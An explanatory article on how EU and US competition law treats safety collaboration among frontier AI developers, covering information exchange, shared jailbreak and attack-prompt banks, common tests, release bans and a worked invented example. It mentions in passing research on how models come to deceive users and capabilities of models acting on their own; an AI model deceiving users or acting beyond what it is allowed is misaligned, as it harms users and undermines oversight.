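# When AI Safety Collaboration Between Competitors Is Lawful: Efficiency Justifications in Competition Law

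## What AI developers do together on safety, and what competition law forbids

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, keeps companies from restraining competition among themselves. Its best-known target is the cartel, a group of sellers who agree on a price. But the law covers much more than prices, and it applies to AI companies just as it does to sellers of sugar or cement. Some AI companies would like to work together to make their products less dangerous, which raises the question of whether rivals may jointly fix a safety problem if doing so limits competition between them.

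Safety collaboration is the work that competing AI developers do jointly to reduce harm from their models. The most important companies here are frontier developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the European Union, whether such collaboration is lawful depends mostly on Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its first paragraph prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and its third paragraph exempts some of them if they bring enough benefit. American law has a similar prohibition but no written list of exceptions, so judges have developed them.

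### The forms of collaboration

Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists the main kinds of safety collaboration between AI developers. In joint testing, developers run the same evaluations or try to break one another's models, since outsiders often find faults that the builders missed. OpenAI and Anthropic piloted this in 2025. Developers can also tell one another about attacks and incidents, such as a near-miss or a prompt that tricked a model into giving dangerous instructions, so that others can fix the same weakness. In pooled research, they exchange safety techniques, share computing power for safety work, or build a model together purely for testing. Common standards are written rules on how to test a model or what safeguards it needs.

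Two other forms of collaboration are closer to the companies' commercial decisions. Developers can agree in advance on a release threshold, a test result that decides whether a model may go on sale. They can also agree to pause, which means stopping or slowing development, for instance when a model turns out to have a dangerous ability.

AI developers do some of this work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum funds independent safety research, and in March 2025 it announced an information-sharing agreement between its members, although Felstead notes that very little about how the sharing works is public. Some members also discuss safety directly. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety coordination with Anthropic and Google DeepMind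 for several weeks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. Lehane compared this to aviation, where competitors have worked together on safety for decades, as Kitson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*.

Lehane saw no need for a waiver from the antitrust laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written a few days earlier that the US government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. But Lehane seems to have been describing discussions of safety work in general, while Amodei was proposing that the whole industry slow down.

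Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined fourteen forms of cooperation under EU law, including some more drastic ones. One is the Assist Clause in OpenAI's charter. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building human-level general AI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. Another is the Windfall Clause, under which a company would commit in advance to share out very large profits from AI. Hua and Belfield accept that such promises could require a company to give up a great deal of profit, or effectively to shut down.

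### Why agreements between rivals are suspect

Competition works largely through uncertainty. A company that does not know what its rivals will charge next month, or what they will launch, has to assume they may do better, so it cuts its price or improves its product. Once rivals tell each other their plans, that pressure drops and customers are worse off. Lawyers call a deal between companies at the same level of a market a horizontal agreement, and they treat it with more suspicion than a contract between a manufacturer and a shop. The EU's Court of Justice held in a 1975 judgment on sugar producers that each company must decide for itself how to act on the market.

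The older cases are about prices, sales volumes and market shares, but discussions of safety can reveal similarly sensitive commercial information. *Collective compliance at the expense of competitive uncertainty?*, an October 2026 post on European Law Blog, gives examples. A risk assessment shows where a company thinks it is weak and where it may invest. Model documentation shows how capable a product is and how close it is to being finished. A plan for introducing safeguards can reveal a release date.

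Citing a regulator's requirements does not help much either. When the Court of Justice considered an exchange of information between Portuguese banks, national consumer law required the banks to disclose some of what they had shared. The Court accepted that compulsory disclosure cannot breach Article 101, but only so far as it has no influence on the market beyond what compliance itself causes. The national court later upheld the infringement finding.

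AI companies also compete on safety. Hua and Belfield call responsible development "an essential competitive parameter", because a company that falls short can lose customers and reputation. If every large developer adopts the same safety standard, none of them has much reason to exceed it. A shared standard can also keep newcomers out. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, a commentary from July 2026, argues that a company that helps to set release thresholds has some influence over when, and whether, a competitor's model meets them. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, had a similar worry about proposals to combine AI regulation with an antitrust exemption, saying this "sure sounds like moat-digging", as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

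The case for collaboration starts from the opposite claim, that rivalry makes products worse in this industry. Felstead describes a race to the bottom, in which all developers would be better off if they all took more care, but each is afraid to be the only one that slows down. Europe's top antitrust enforcer disagrees, according to the headline of Perlman (2026), *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. Each side is probably right about some risks. Customers notice when a chatbot insults them or gets their tax return wrong, and they can switch to another. But fear of losing customers gives a developer much less reason to stop its chatbot from helping a stranger attack a hospital's computers, because customers don't notice that risk.

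### What the law prohibits

Article 101(1) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020) prohibits an agreement only if it meets three conditions.

The prohibition requires some form of coordination between "undertakings", the treaty's term for businesses of any legal form, including nonprofits. A signed contract counts, and so does a decision by an association of companies, which could include a body like the Frontier Model Forum. So does a "concerted practice", where companies knowingly cooperate without a formal agreement instead of accepting the risks of competing independently. Exchanging information through an intermediary is treated the same as exchanging it directly.

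The coordination must also have as its "object or effect" the prevention, restriction or distortion of competition. Article 101(1) lists examples, beginning with price fixing. The second example, which matters most for AI, is agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". On its face, an agreement to hold back a model limits technical development.

Finally, the agreement must be capable of affecting trade between EU member states. Agreements about a product that companies sell online across the whole Union almost always meet this condition. Having a head office in California does not exempt a company. Hua and Belfield point out that any foreign company with customers or activities in the EU can fall under the rule.

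Restrictions by "object" and by "effect" require different proof. A restriction by object is an agreement so harmful by its nature that the authority need not prove what it did to the market. Price fixing is the standard case. A restriction by effect breaches the rule only if the authority shows that the agreement has harmed competition or is likely to. To show this, the authority must compare the market with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the agreement. That takes economic evidence and often years of work, so a breach is much harder to prove when an agreement is classed as a restriction by effect.

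An agreement can be a restriction by object even if its motives are good. In 2008 the Court of Justice held that a plan by Irish beef processors to cut capacity was a restriction by object, although they meant it to rescue a struggling industry. Safety collaborations could be classified either way. Huijts, in *Pacing Frontier AI Models*, separates genuine safety cooperation from coordination that aims to limit output or protect incumbents, and thinks carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be possible if they do not hinder entry or expansion. A more worried post on European Law Blog suggests that exchanging some kinds of compliance information might in principle count as a restriction by object.

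The American counterpart is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". Read literally, that would cover most business contracts. Courts therefore condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification (the per se rule) and judge the rest by comparing the harm to competition with the competitive benefits (the rule of reason). Pacing agreements, in which frontier developers agree to slow or pause the development or release of more capable models, are also open to challenge under Section 1. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a plaintiff can describe them as agreements to restrict output.

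### What a breach costs

In the EU, a company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, which includes everything it sells, not only the product concerned. A company with a turnover of €300 billion a year, mostly from advertising or cloud computing, could in theory be fined €30 billion over an agreement about chatbots, while a start-up in the same agreement would risk far less. The Commission can also order the companies to stop.

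A prohibited agreement is also automatically void, as the law firm Willkie notes in its overview of Article 101. If four developers promise each other not to release a dangerous model and the promise breaches Article 101, they cannot enforce it in court against a developer that breaks it.

Hua and Belfield warn that private claims can far exceed the fine. They cite a British suit against Mastercard that sought £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers, after a Commission decision that had imposed no fine. The case later settled for £200 million. In the United States, Section 4 of the Clayton Act lets private plaintiffs recover three times the loss they prove, plus their lawyers' fees. These treble damages give lawyers a strong reason to bring cases even when the government has no interest in them.

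Felstead argues that the mere possibility of a competition law case may deter companies from useful collaboration, even where their fear has no good legal basis. In 2024, Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on what safety coordination the antitrust laws allow.

### The excuse in Article 101(3)

An agreement that restricts competition under Article 101(1) is still lawful if it meets four conditions. In plain words:

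1. The agreement must bring an efficiency gain, that is, an objective benefit such as a better product, a lower cost or a new technology. Extra profit from reduced rivalry does not count.
2. The restriction must be necessary. Neither the agreement nor any single term in it may go further than the benefit requires.
3. Consumers must get a fair share of the benefit, enough at least to make up for the harm that the agreement does them.
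4. The agreement must not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products in question.

An agreement must meet all four conditions, so one that fails any of them remains prohibited, however well it meets the others. A large safety benefit, for example, cannot justify an unnecessary restriction.

Article 2 of the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (2003) divides the burden of proof. Whoever alleges an infringement must first prove that the agreement restricts competition. If they fail, the companies don't need to justify it. If they succeed, the companies must prove that all four conditions for justifying it hold. This is hard for AI safety agreements, because much of the benefit is accidents that did not happen. If the evidence leaves it unclear whether a joint measure prevented any harm, the companies lose.

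Companies and their lawyers also have to judge for themselves whether an agreement meets the conditions. Under Article 1 of the same regulation, an agreement is lawful if it meets them and unlawful if it does not, with "no prior decision to that effect being required". Companies therefore do not apply for a permit, and an authority or a national court may disagree with their assessment years later. If an agreement does satisfy Article 101(3), member states may not use stricter competition laws of their own to forbid it.

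As far as the public record shows in early December 2026, no court or competition authority in the EU or the United States has ruled on an AI safety agreement, so for now general rules have to be applied to new facts. The closest thing to a ruling is a pending lawsuit. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They say that the companies' leaders agreed to a slowdown when they publicly backed Amodei's essay, and that companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), published in November, reports the filing and no decision. Enforcers have not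 taken a position either. Perlman reports that a senior American official wanted to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

### An invented example

Suppose that four developers together make 70% of EU sales of general-purpose assistants, the chatbots that people use for anything from drafting letters to writing code. They sign an agreement with two parts:

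(a) They will share a bank of attack prompts, meaning inputs that have made a model produce harmful output, and jointly build one filter that blocks such output.

(b) None of them will release a model that fails a common test.

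## Which shared safety work needs no justification

The four conditions of Article 101(3) matter only after somebody has shown that an agreement restricts competition. Much safety collaboration needs no justification, because the companies have not agreed on anything or because their agreement hardly affects competition. The main guide is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the applicability of Article 101* (2023), which explain how the Commission, the EU's competition enforcer, assesses agreements between competitors. The Guidelines do not bind the Court of Justice. They also contain no example about AI safety, so developers have to reason from examples about medicines, cars and counterfeit goods.

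### Acting alone, and agreements that hardly touch competition

Article 101 covers only coordination, so it does not apply when a developer decides by itself never to release a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. A rival may read that policy and copy it, since the law lets companies adapt to what their competitors do.

Public statements can still carry legal risk. In one of the European Commission's examples, a chief executive tells investors that the industry needs higher prices and that she would follow any increase her competitors announce. If competitors respond in kind, this may be a restriction by object, even though everyone spoke in public. The Commission advises companies not to announce strategic steps that depend on what their rivals do. "We will pause if the others pause" depends on rivals in this way, unlike "we will not release a model that fails this test."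 The Californian lawsuit over the companies' support for Amodei's essay raises a similar question under American law.

A real agreement can also escape the prohibition if its effect on competition is too small. The Commission generally accepts this where competitors together hold no more than 10% of any affected market. Two start-ups with 3% each could therefore agree to run the same safety tests with little legal risk. But the 10% rule does not cover restrictions by object, so the same start-ups could not agree on prices.

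Large developers' market shares are far above 10%, so for them it matters more whether the agreement affects something companies compete on, such as price, output, quality or innovation. The Commission's examples of harmless agreements concern sustainability. Competitors may agree to stop using disposable plastics in their own offices, or run a joint campaign to tell customers about the damage their consumption does. They may also keep a shared database of suppliers with good or bad labour practices, if nobody has to act on it. By the same reasoning, AI developers could probably agree on how to protect their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, or jointly warn the public about scams that use cloned voices.

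The Commission also sees little risk in a joint project that none of the companies could carry out alone, unless they could have done it together on less restrictive terms. Frontier developers can rarely make this argument for research, since they have plenty of money and staff. They have a better case for joint work on attacks, because when an attacker blocked by one chatbot moves on to another, each company sees only part of what happened.

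### Conduct that the law requires

Article 101 does not apply where legislation requires the conduct or leaves companies no room to compete. The courts have read this exception narrowly, and encouragement from a public authority is not enough. If a minister urges developers to regulate themselves and they do so by agreement, Article 101 still applies.

In the Portuguese banking case, consumer law required only part of the disclosure, and this partial duty helped the banks little. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-298/22* (2024), fourteen credit institutions, including the country's six largest, had exchanged information for more than ten years, and Portugal's competition authority had fined them €225 million in total. As Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Standalone information exchange* (2024) explains, a duty to publish does not protect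 companies that exchange more than they have to publish, or exchange it before the duty applies.

AI developers face a version of this problem under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 56 provides for codes of practice, which set out how developers of general-purpose models can meet their legal duties. Developers help write these codes but do not have to sign them. The European Law Blog post on joint compliance explains that regulators like this method because companies know far more about their products than officials do, and they share some of that knowledge in a joint forum. But the forum can also become a permanent channel through which competitors learn about each other. The post criticizes the EU for encouraging collective compliance without building competition law into the design of the forums, so that Article 101 applies to them only from outside.

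The Act requires developers to document their models and to assess the risks of the most capable ones, but it does not require them to share these documents with competitors. Sending a risk assessment only to the regulator therefore carries little competition-law risk, but a developer that shares it with competitors in a working group cannot rely on the Act as a defence.

The European Commission advises companies that share information because of a regulation to share only what the rule requires and to use ranges or combined figures where they can. They can also hire an independent trustee, who collects each company's data in confidence and returns only a merged version. In the Commission's example, a regulation lets companies share data to avoid repeating tests on animals, but they may not add technical information beyond what it requires. Tests for dangerous abilities in AI models are also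 costly to repeat, so developers could follow the same approach.

### Restrictions that a lawful project depends on

Sometimes a harmless project works only if the participants accept restrictions on their freedom. Lawyers call such a restriction an ancillary restraint. If the project itself falls outside Article 101(1), the restraint does too, but only if the project would be impossible without it, not just harder or less profitable. The restraint must also be proportionate to the project's aims.

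If two developers swap prompts that break each other's models, a promise of secrecy is very likely ancillary, because neither would hand over its prompts if the other could publish them or use them in advertising. A promise not to hire each other's safety researchers is different because the exchange could go ahead without it, even if the promise made the exchange more comfortable. It would also be legally risky. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* reports that, in a case about the food delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo, the Commission treated an agreement not to hire each other's employees as a restriction by object.

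### Rules that serve a public aim

The Court of Justice has created another exception, which at first sight seems to fit AI safety work. In *Wouters* (2002), it accepted a Dutch bar rule that stopped lawyers from forming partnerships with accountants. The rule limited competition, but the bar could reasonably think it necessary for the proper practice of law. In *Meca-Medina* (2006), the Court applied the same reasoning to anti-doping rules that two swimmers had challenged. Rules of this kind fall outside Article 101(1), so nobody has to prove an efficiency gain or a benefit to consumers.

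In December 2023 the Court narrowed the exception in three judgments on sport. The cases concerned the power of football's governing bodies to block a rival competition (*European Superleague*), a skating federation's penalties for athletes who took part in unauthorised events (*International Skating Union*), and Belgian football's quotas for home-grown players (*Royal Antwerp*). The Court held that the exception does not cover restrictions by object, which can be lawful only under Article 101(3), however good their aim.

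Two judgments in July 2026 followed that approach. In *ROGON v Deutscher Fußball-Bund* (2026), the Court considered the German football association's rules on players' agents, and a week later it considered FIFA's worldwide rules, which include a cap on agents' fees. According to Macfarlanes' *ROGON, RRC Sports and the football ecosystem*, such rules can benefit from the exception if they are not restrictions by object, are justified by a legitimate public interest, and are necessary and proportionate. The German courts still have to decide the last two points. The exception can apply even though the agents are not members of the associations.

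Frontier developers would have some trouble relying on these cases. The bar regulates a profession and FIFA regulates a sport, while the Frontier Model Forum is a group of six companies that would be writing rules for themselves and perhaps for their competitors. Advocate General Emiliou, who advised the Court on the football cases, proposed some safeguards against abuse of the exception. As Kluwer Competition Law Blog summarises them, the rules should have a link to a recognised public interest and some acceptance by the state, and the association should adopt them transparently. A safety rule that a public regulator had endorsed would do much better on that test than one the Forum had adopted in private.

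The context of an agreement may also affect whether it is a restriction by object. In *LPFP v Autoridade da Concorrência* (2026), the Court considered an agreement that Portuguese football clubs made when Covid-19 interrupted the 2019–20 season. The clubs agreed not to sign players who had unilaterally ended their contracts with other clubs. Agreements like this are normally restrictions by object. But as De Bandt's *CD Tondela (C-133/24)* reads the judgment, such an agreement may still be compatible with Article 101 if it also pursues a pro-competitive aim linked to its context. Developers who reacted together to a sudden danger could try to rely on this, but a permanent rule about all future models looks much less like an emergency measure.

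### Joint research

A block exemption is an EU regulation that excuses a whole category of agreements in advance. The research and development exemption, Regulation 2023/1066, runs until June 2035. If an agreement meets its conditions, the companies don't need to analyze it further unless an authority later withdraws the benefit. The regulation defines research broadly enough to include technical testing. The companies can use a joint team, jointly hire someone else or divide the work.

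Every participant must have full access to the final results for further research and commercial use. If the participants do not exploit the results jointly, each must also be able to get any existing know-how of the others that it needs to use the results. If competitors are involved, their combined share of the relevant market must not exceed 25% when they sign the agreement.

The regulation also contains a list of "hardcore" restrictions. A single one of these removes the exemption from the entire agreement. Participants may not:

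- stop each other from doing research in unrelated fields, or in the same field once the joint work is over;
- limit output or sales, apart from a few exceptions for jointly exploited results;
- fix the prices of the resulting products, again with an exception for joint selling;
- prevent each other from serving customers who approach them unasked, unless one participant has an exclusive licence to the results.

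The 25% limit is the main obstacle for frontier developers. A filter that makes existing chatbots safer improves an existing product, so the developers must count their shares of that product's market. Any project that includes most of the leading companies will exceed the limit.

However, the limit does not apply to early research that is not yet closely related to a specific product. Much of the work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could qualify. The limit also does not apply to products that create entirely new demand, such as the first vaccine against a virus.

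The European Commission can still withdraw the exemption if a project would substantially restrict competition in innovation. In one of its examples, two companies are each about 18 months from launching the same new kind of electronic component, and nobody else is working on one. They form a joint venture, one of them abandons its prototype, and they expect to launch in less than a year. The Commission nevertheless thinks the agreement probably restricts competition, partly because it lets both companies avoid a race to be first. This reasoning matters for AI safety collaboration because its advocates often want to slow a similar race.

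A project that falls outside the block exemption can still be lawful, but the companies must assess the agreement individually. The Commission accepts that cooperation on basic research generally does not restrict competition, and that research agreements rarely restrict it if each company exploits the results separately. If four developers jointly study how models come to deceive their users, and each then uses the findings in its own way, they probably need neither the block exemption nor Article 101(3).

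### Open standards

Common standards are easier to place outside the prohibition because the Commission has set out clear conditions. A standard generally does not restrict competition if all competitors in the affected markets can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, compliance is voluntary, and everyone can access it for free or on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

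Frontier developers could meet these conditions for a common safety test. They would have to invite smaller companies, announce the work in good time and publish the test. A test that six companies wrote in private would fail the conditions on participation and transparency. That alone would not make the test unlawful, but the companies would have to examine its effects, including whether it keeps newcomers out.

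The hardest condition for safety work to meet is that compliance must be voluntary, because a voluntary test gives little protection against a developer that ignores its own bad result. If members instead promise to make only products that meet the standard, the risk under Article 101(1) rises considerably, and in some circumstances the promise could be a restriction by object. The Commission cites an old decision about Philips video recorders, where manufacturers had to use one cassette system and could not switch to another. Pressuring outsiders to withdraw products that don't meet the standard is a restriction by object.

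The Commission is more generous to environmental and social standards, which may bind the participants if they remain free to exceed the standard and outsiders remain free to ignore it. Companies use this "soft safe harbour" mainly for assurance in advance that an agreement is probably lawful. Among other conditions, the standard must not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, unless the participants hold no more than 20% of the market. The safe harbour excludes agreements that limit the participants' output, so a release ban would not qualify even if AI safety counted as a sustainability goal.

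In 2021, Hua and Belfield recommended that companies start now on standards and information exchange, which they see as near-term ways to build trust between developers. They argue that shared incident reports and industry safety benchmarks can benefit every participant and, if carefully structured, should not raise serious concerns. The 2023 Guidelines support this view for open standards. Information exchange needs more care, because whether it is lawful depends on what the companies tell each other.

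### What developers may tell each other

Competitors restrict competition by object if they exchange commercially sensitive information that can remove uncertainty about when and how each will change its conduct on the market. The information need not be about prices. The European Commission lists cases in which companies broke this rule by sharing their future production capacity, commercial strategy or the characteristics of their future products.

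A company can also be liable for merely receiving information, even at a single meeting. If a rival reveals its plans in a meeting, the law presumes that everyone present will take them into account. To avoid liability, a participant must either object clearly and leave if the discussion continues, or report the matter to the authorities.

The Commission regards some kinds of information as generally harmless, including non-confidential technical matters that concern the whole industry, such as standards and health and safety, and scientific data without strategic value. Old data is safer to share than new data. In past cases the Commission has treated information about individual companies as historical once it was more than a year old, although the period depends on the industry. It could well be shorter for AI, where a model may be obsolete within months.

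Only a few companies build frontier models, which makes it easier for them to coordinate and to notice if one of them stops coordinating. But their products and market positions change quickly, and the Commission considers coordination less likely in unstable markets.

Safety data can be sorted by how much it reveals about a developer's future conduct:

| Safety data | What a competitor learns about future conduct | Likely position under Article 101(1) |
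|---|---|---|
| Attack signatures | Almost nothing | Outside the prohibition |
| Incident reports | Little, unless they describe planned changes | Usually outside, if they stick to past facts |
| Test results for a released model | Little, since competitors can test it themselves | Usually outside |
| Test results for an unreleased model | How good the next product is and how close it is to launch | Risky without an independent tester |
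| Compute plans | Future capacity to train and run models | Possibly a restriction by object |
| Release dates | The conduct itself | Probably a restriction by object |

Attack signatures are patterns that identify a known attack, such as the wording of a malicious prompt. They describe the attacker rather than the company. The closest example in the Guidelines is social media platforms telling each other who is selling counterfeit goods. The Commission thinks this is not a restriction by object and the information is unlikely to be commercially sensitive. It still recommends that the platforms document their exchanges and share only what they need to identify the counterfeiter.

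Incident reports and test results are harder to classify because they can also reveal commercial information. An account of how a chatbot helped a criminal last month mostly describes past events. If the developer adds that it will fix the problem in the next version, due in March, it also discloses a release date. Compute plans, meaning how many chips and how much data-centre capacity a developer will have, are the AI industry's equivalent of production capacity.

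The European Law Blog post argues for more suspicion about the middle of this list, because a company's safety tests can help competitors estimate its compliance costs and the performance thresholds it has set for itself. In its review of Microsoft's purchase of LinkedIn, the Commission treated privacy protection as something on which companies compete, and the post suggests that other compliance choices could be similar. Whether the information is legally a trade secret matters less than whether exchanging it reduces uncertainty about what competitors will do. This argument is persuasive for documents about unreleased models, but much less so for a list of malicious prompts.

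Developers can often make the difficult categories legally safer by limiting who sees the data. An independent laboratory could test an unreleased model, give the results only to its developer, and publish combined figures for the industry a year later. Within each company, a "clean team" with no role in commercial decisions could handle the data that competitors send. The European Commission also suggests bringing a competition lawyer to meetings and keeping accurate minutes.

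Companies outside the exchange can also be at a disadvantage if most of the market shares valuable data that they cannot get. In 2022 the Commission decided a case about an Irish insurance database whose participants made up 98% of the market. A pool of attack data should therefore be open to smaller developers on objective terms. The organisers may charge a reasonable fee or require newcomers to contribute data. They could presumably also require good security, since working attacks could be misused.

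### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum's voluntary 2025 agreement, signed by all its member companies, is the main working example of such an exchange. According to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, it covers vulnerabilities, threats and "capabilities of concern". Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards) and data poisoning (planting harmful material in a model's training data). Threat information includes who is attacking the models and how. Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, for example in cyberattacks, in developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or through a model acting on its own.

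The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The first two are among the safest in the table. Sharing capabilities of concern is more delicate, because news that a competitor's unreleased model has become much better at hacking also reveals something about a future product. The Forum's original announcement even mentioned "capability advances". A warning about the danger can, and usually should, leave out the model's name and launch date.

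The Frontier Model Forum worked with its members' lawyers to define the scope of the agreement, but it apparently still sees legal obstacles. In an issue brief, it called for clearer frameworks and protections to encourage responsible information sharing (Frontier Model Forum, 2026).

### The car makers' cartel

Lawful technical cooperation can turn into a cartel, as a case about diesel cars shows. Daimler, BMW, Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche held regular technical meetings about a system that cleans exhaust gases by injecting a liquid called AdBlue. They could lawfully develop this technology together, but the European Commission found that they had also agreed not to clean the gases better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so. In July 2021 it fined the Volkswagen group and BMW about €875 million. Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

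The companies had agreed not to compete on how clean their cars were, and the Commission treated this as a restriction by object even though they had not fixed any prices. It had no objection to other parts of the cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank.

AI developers could easily make the same mistake. Four companies that build a safety filter together are doing something similar to the car makers' cooperation on clean technology. But if they also agree that the filter is good enough and that none of them will spend money on a better one, they have repeated the car makers' mistake. The same is true if they agree to run only the tests that the AI Act requires. The European Commission warns that this can begin in a lobbying group. Competitors may compare the environmental features of existing products to prepare a common position on new legislation, but they run a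 serious risk of breaking competition law once they discuss products in development.

A shared minimum safety standard is much easier to defend than a shared maximum, because each company remains free to exceed the minimum. However, a binding minimum can still delay products or keep them off the market.

### The four developers' agreement

Part (a) of the invented agreement, in which four developers with 70% of EU sales share attack prompts and build a filter, probably needs no justification. The prompts reveal almost nothing about any developer's plans. The developers should let smaller companies join on reasonable terms and avoid discussing product plans. The block exemption does not cover the filter, because 70% is far above the limit. But if each developer is free to use the filter as it likes, improve it, or replace it with its own, it is hard to see how the filter would restrict competition.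 Exchanging the details engineers need to make the filter work is covered as ancillary to the project.

Part (b), the promise not to release a model that fails a common test, will need justification under Article 101(3). No law requires the promise, and it is not ancillary because the developers can share prompts and build a filter without it. It makes a standard binding and limits what each company may sell, which the block exemption would treat as a hardcore restriction at any market share. The public-interest exception is unavailable if the promise is a restriction by object, and uncertain if it is not. Even if an authority had to prove the promise's effects, it could point to four companies with 70% of the market and a promise that directly controls their sales.

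The developers would also be safer keeping the prompt bank separate from the release ban. When an exchange of information helps companies monitor a cartel, the Commission assesses it as part of that cartel. If the developers used the prompt bank to check compliance with the release ban, an authority that condemned the ban as a cartel could condemn the otherwise harmless prompt bank too.

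## Whether safer AI counts as an efficiency gain

Part (b) of the invented agreement, the promise not to release a model that fails a common test, needs a justification. To meet the first condition of Article 101(3), the promise must improve how goods are made or distributed, or promote technical or economic progress. The condition covers services too, so it applies to chatbots.

### What the Commission accepts as a gain

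The main guide to this condition is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 81(3) of the Treaty* (2004), which use the provision's old number. The benefit must be objective, regardless of how much the companies value it. Competitors who fix prices sell less, so they spend less on production, and they can often cut marketing too. The Commission ignores these savings because they come from market power and create nothing of value. By the same reasoning, developers that stopped competing on safety and then dismissed half their safety researchers could not count the saved salaries as an efficiency gain.

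The benefit must normally also follow directly from the agreement. The Commission accepts, for example, that higher profits may let companies invest more in research, but considers the connection too indirect. This weakens the popular argument that AI developers who race less will have more time and money for safety. A release ban does not oblige them to spend the time that way. The link would be much more direct if each company had to contribute researchers to a specific joint project.

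The companies must then explain:

- what kind of gain they claim;
- how the agreement causes it;
- how likely and how large it is;
- how and when they will achieve it.

For cost savings, the Commission expects a calculation that is as accurate as reasonably possible and based on verifiable data. Suppose each of the four developers spends €20 million a year looking for ways to attack its own model, and much of this work overlaps. If a joint team did the common part for €15 million, and each company still spent €8 million on problems specific to its own model, the total would fall from €80 million to €47 million. The developers would have to show where each figure came from. They would also have to show that the joint team found as many attacks as before, because otherwise part of the saving would come from doing less safety work.

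For gains in quality, the companies must describe in detail what improves and why this is an objective economic benefit. The Commission does not demand the same kind of calculation, but the size of the gain still matters because it must eventually outweigh the harm to competition. Economists have written manuals on this sort of proof, such as Copenhagen Economics' 161-page *Practical methods to assess efficiency gains* (2006).

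### Safety as product quality

One of the Commission's examples of a quality gain concerns safety. Two companies jointly develop a tyre made of separate cells, so that a puncture in one cell does not affect the others and the tyre cannot collapse. The Commission counts the extra safety as an objective benefit, without mentioning accident statistics.

Many harmful outputs are product defects in the same sense. A chatbot that invents a drug dose or encourages a user's delusions is a worse product than one that doesn't, so a joint technique for preventing this improves the product. The comparison works less well when the output harms somebody else, because the buyer may not benefit from the improvement as a driver benefits from a safer tyre. A customer who asks a chatbot for malware and is refused receives less than they wanted, and most other customers notice nothing. For these outputs, developers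 would do better to rely on "technical progress", which does not depend on what the buyer wants. A model that can tell a malicious question about chemistry from a student's homework is technically better than one that answers both or refuses both. Buyers must also receive a fair share of the benefit, which is a separate condition.

Critics reply that safety is a public aim and that competition law is the wrong place to pursue it. Colangelo (2024), in *The EU Commission's Guidelines on Horizontal Cooperation Agreements*, describes the dispute over sustainability as part of a larger discussion about using antitrust law for non-economic objectives. Some case law supports the critics. Hilti, a maker of nail guns, tried to stop customers from using other companies' nails and argued that those nails were unsafe. In 1991 the EU's lower court answered that Britain had laws against dangerous products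 and authorities to enforce them, so it was not a dominant company's task to eliminate products it considered dangerous. Hilti acted alone, but four developers with 70% of the market take on a similar task when they decide which models are too dangerous to sell.

The European Commission's 2004 Guidelines fall between these views. Under them, aims from other parts of the treaty count only as far as they fit within the four conditions. Developers therefore have to identify a product or technology that gets better, and cannot rely only on the importance of public safety.

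The Commission also rejects any claim that companies need a restrictive agreement to ensure fair conditions of competition, because ensuring them is the legislator's job. Developers will be tempted to make this claim, since a careful company does not want to lose customers to a careless one. They would do better to prove that no company would install the safeguard without the agreement.

The critics' objection is much stronger against a release ban than against a shared filter, because a filter adds something to the product, as the cells do to the tyre, while a ban keeps a product off the market. The Commission observes that gains generally arise when companies combine their assets to do what they could not do as efficiently alone, and companies that only promise not to sell something combine no assets. A ban could still bring a gain if it made developers fix models they would otherwise have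 released with the fault.

### The parallel with sustainability

The European Commission has already faced a similar question about environmental benefits such as cleaner rivers, which also reach people who never buy the product in question. In the sustainability chapter of its 2023 Guidelines, it interpreted the first condition broadly rather than creating a separate exemption for such benefits. Less polluting production, more resilient infrastructure and better products can all count if the gain is objective, concrete and verifiable. Companies that claim to reduce water pollution must explain exactly how their agreement does so and estimate by how much.

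The Commission's reason for allowing competitors to cooperate on sustainability also applies to AI. *Sustainability Agreements in the EU* (Kloub, Carroll and Dainesi Signoret, 2023) reports the Commission's view that collaboration between competitors can address some market failures that regulation cannot fully cure. A chatbot that helps a criminal harms strangers, much as a factory's waste harms people downstream, and in both cases the producer does not bear all of the harm.

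It is less clear whether AI safety is itself a sustainability objective. According to Slaughter and May's *European Commission clarifies sustainability rules in revised Horizontal Guidelines*, the definition covers activities that support economic, environmental and social development, including labour and human rights. Reed Smith's *The EU's new horizontal guidelines* adds animal welfare, and notes that Britain's draft guidance at the time covered only environmental and climate agreements. If animal welfare is a sustainability objective, it would be odd to exclude protecting hospital patients from cyberattacks.

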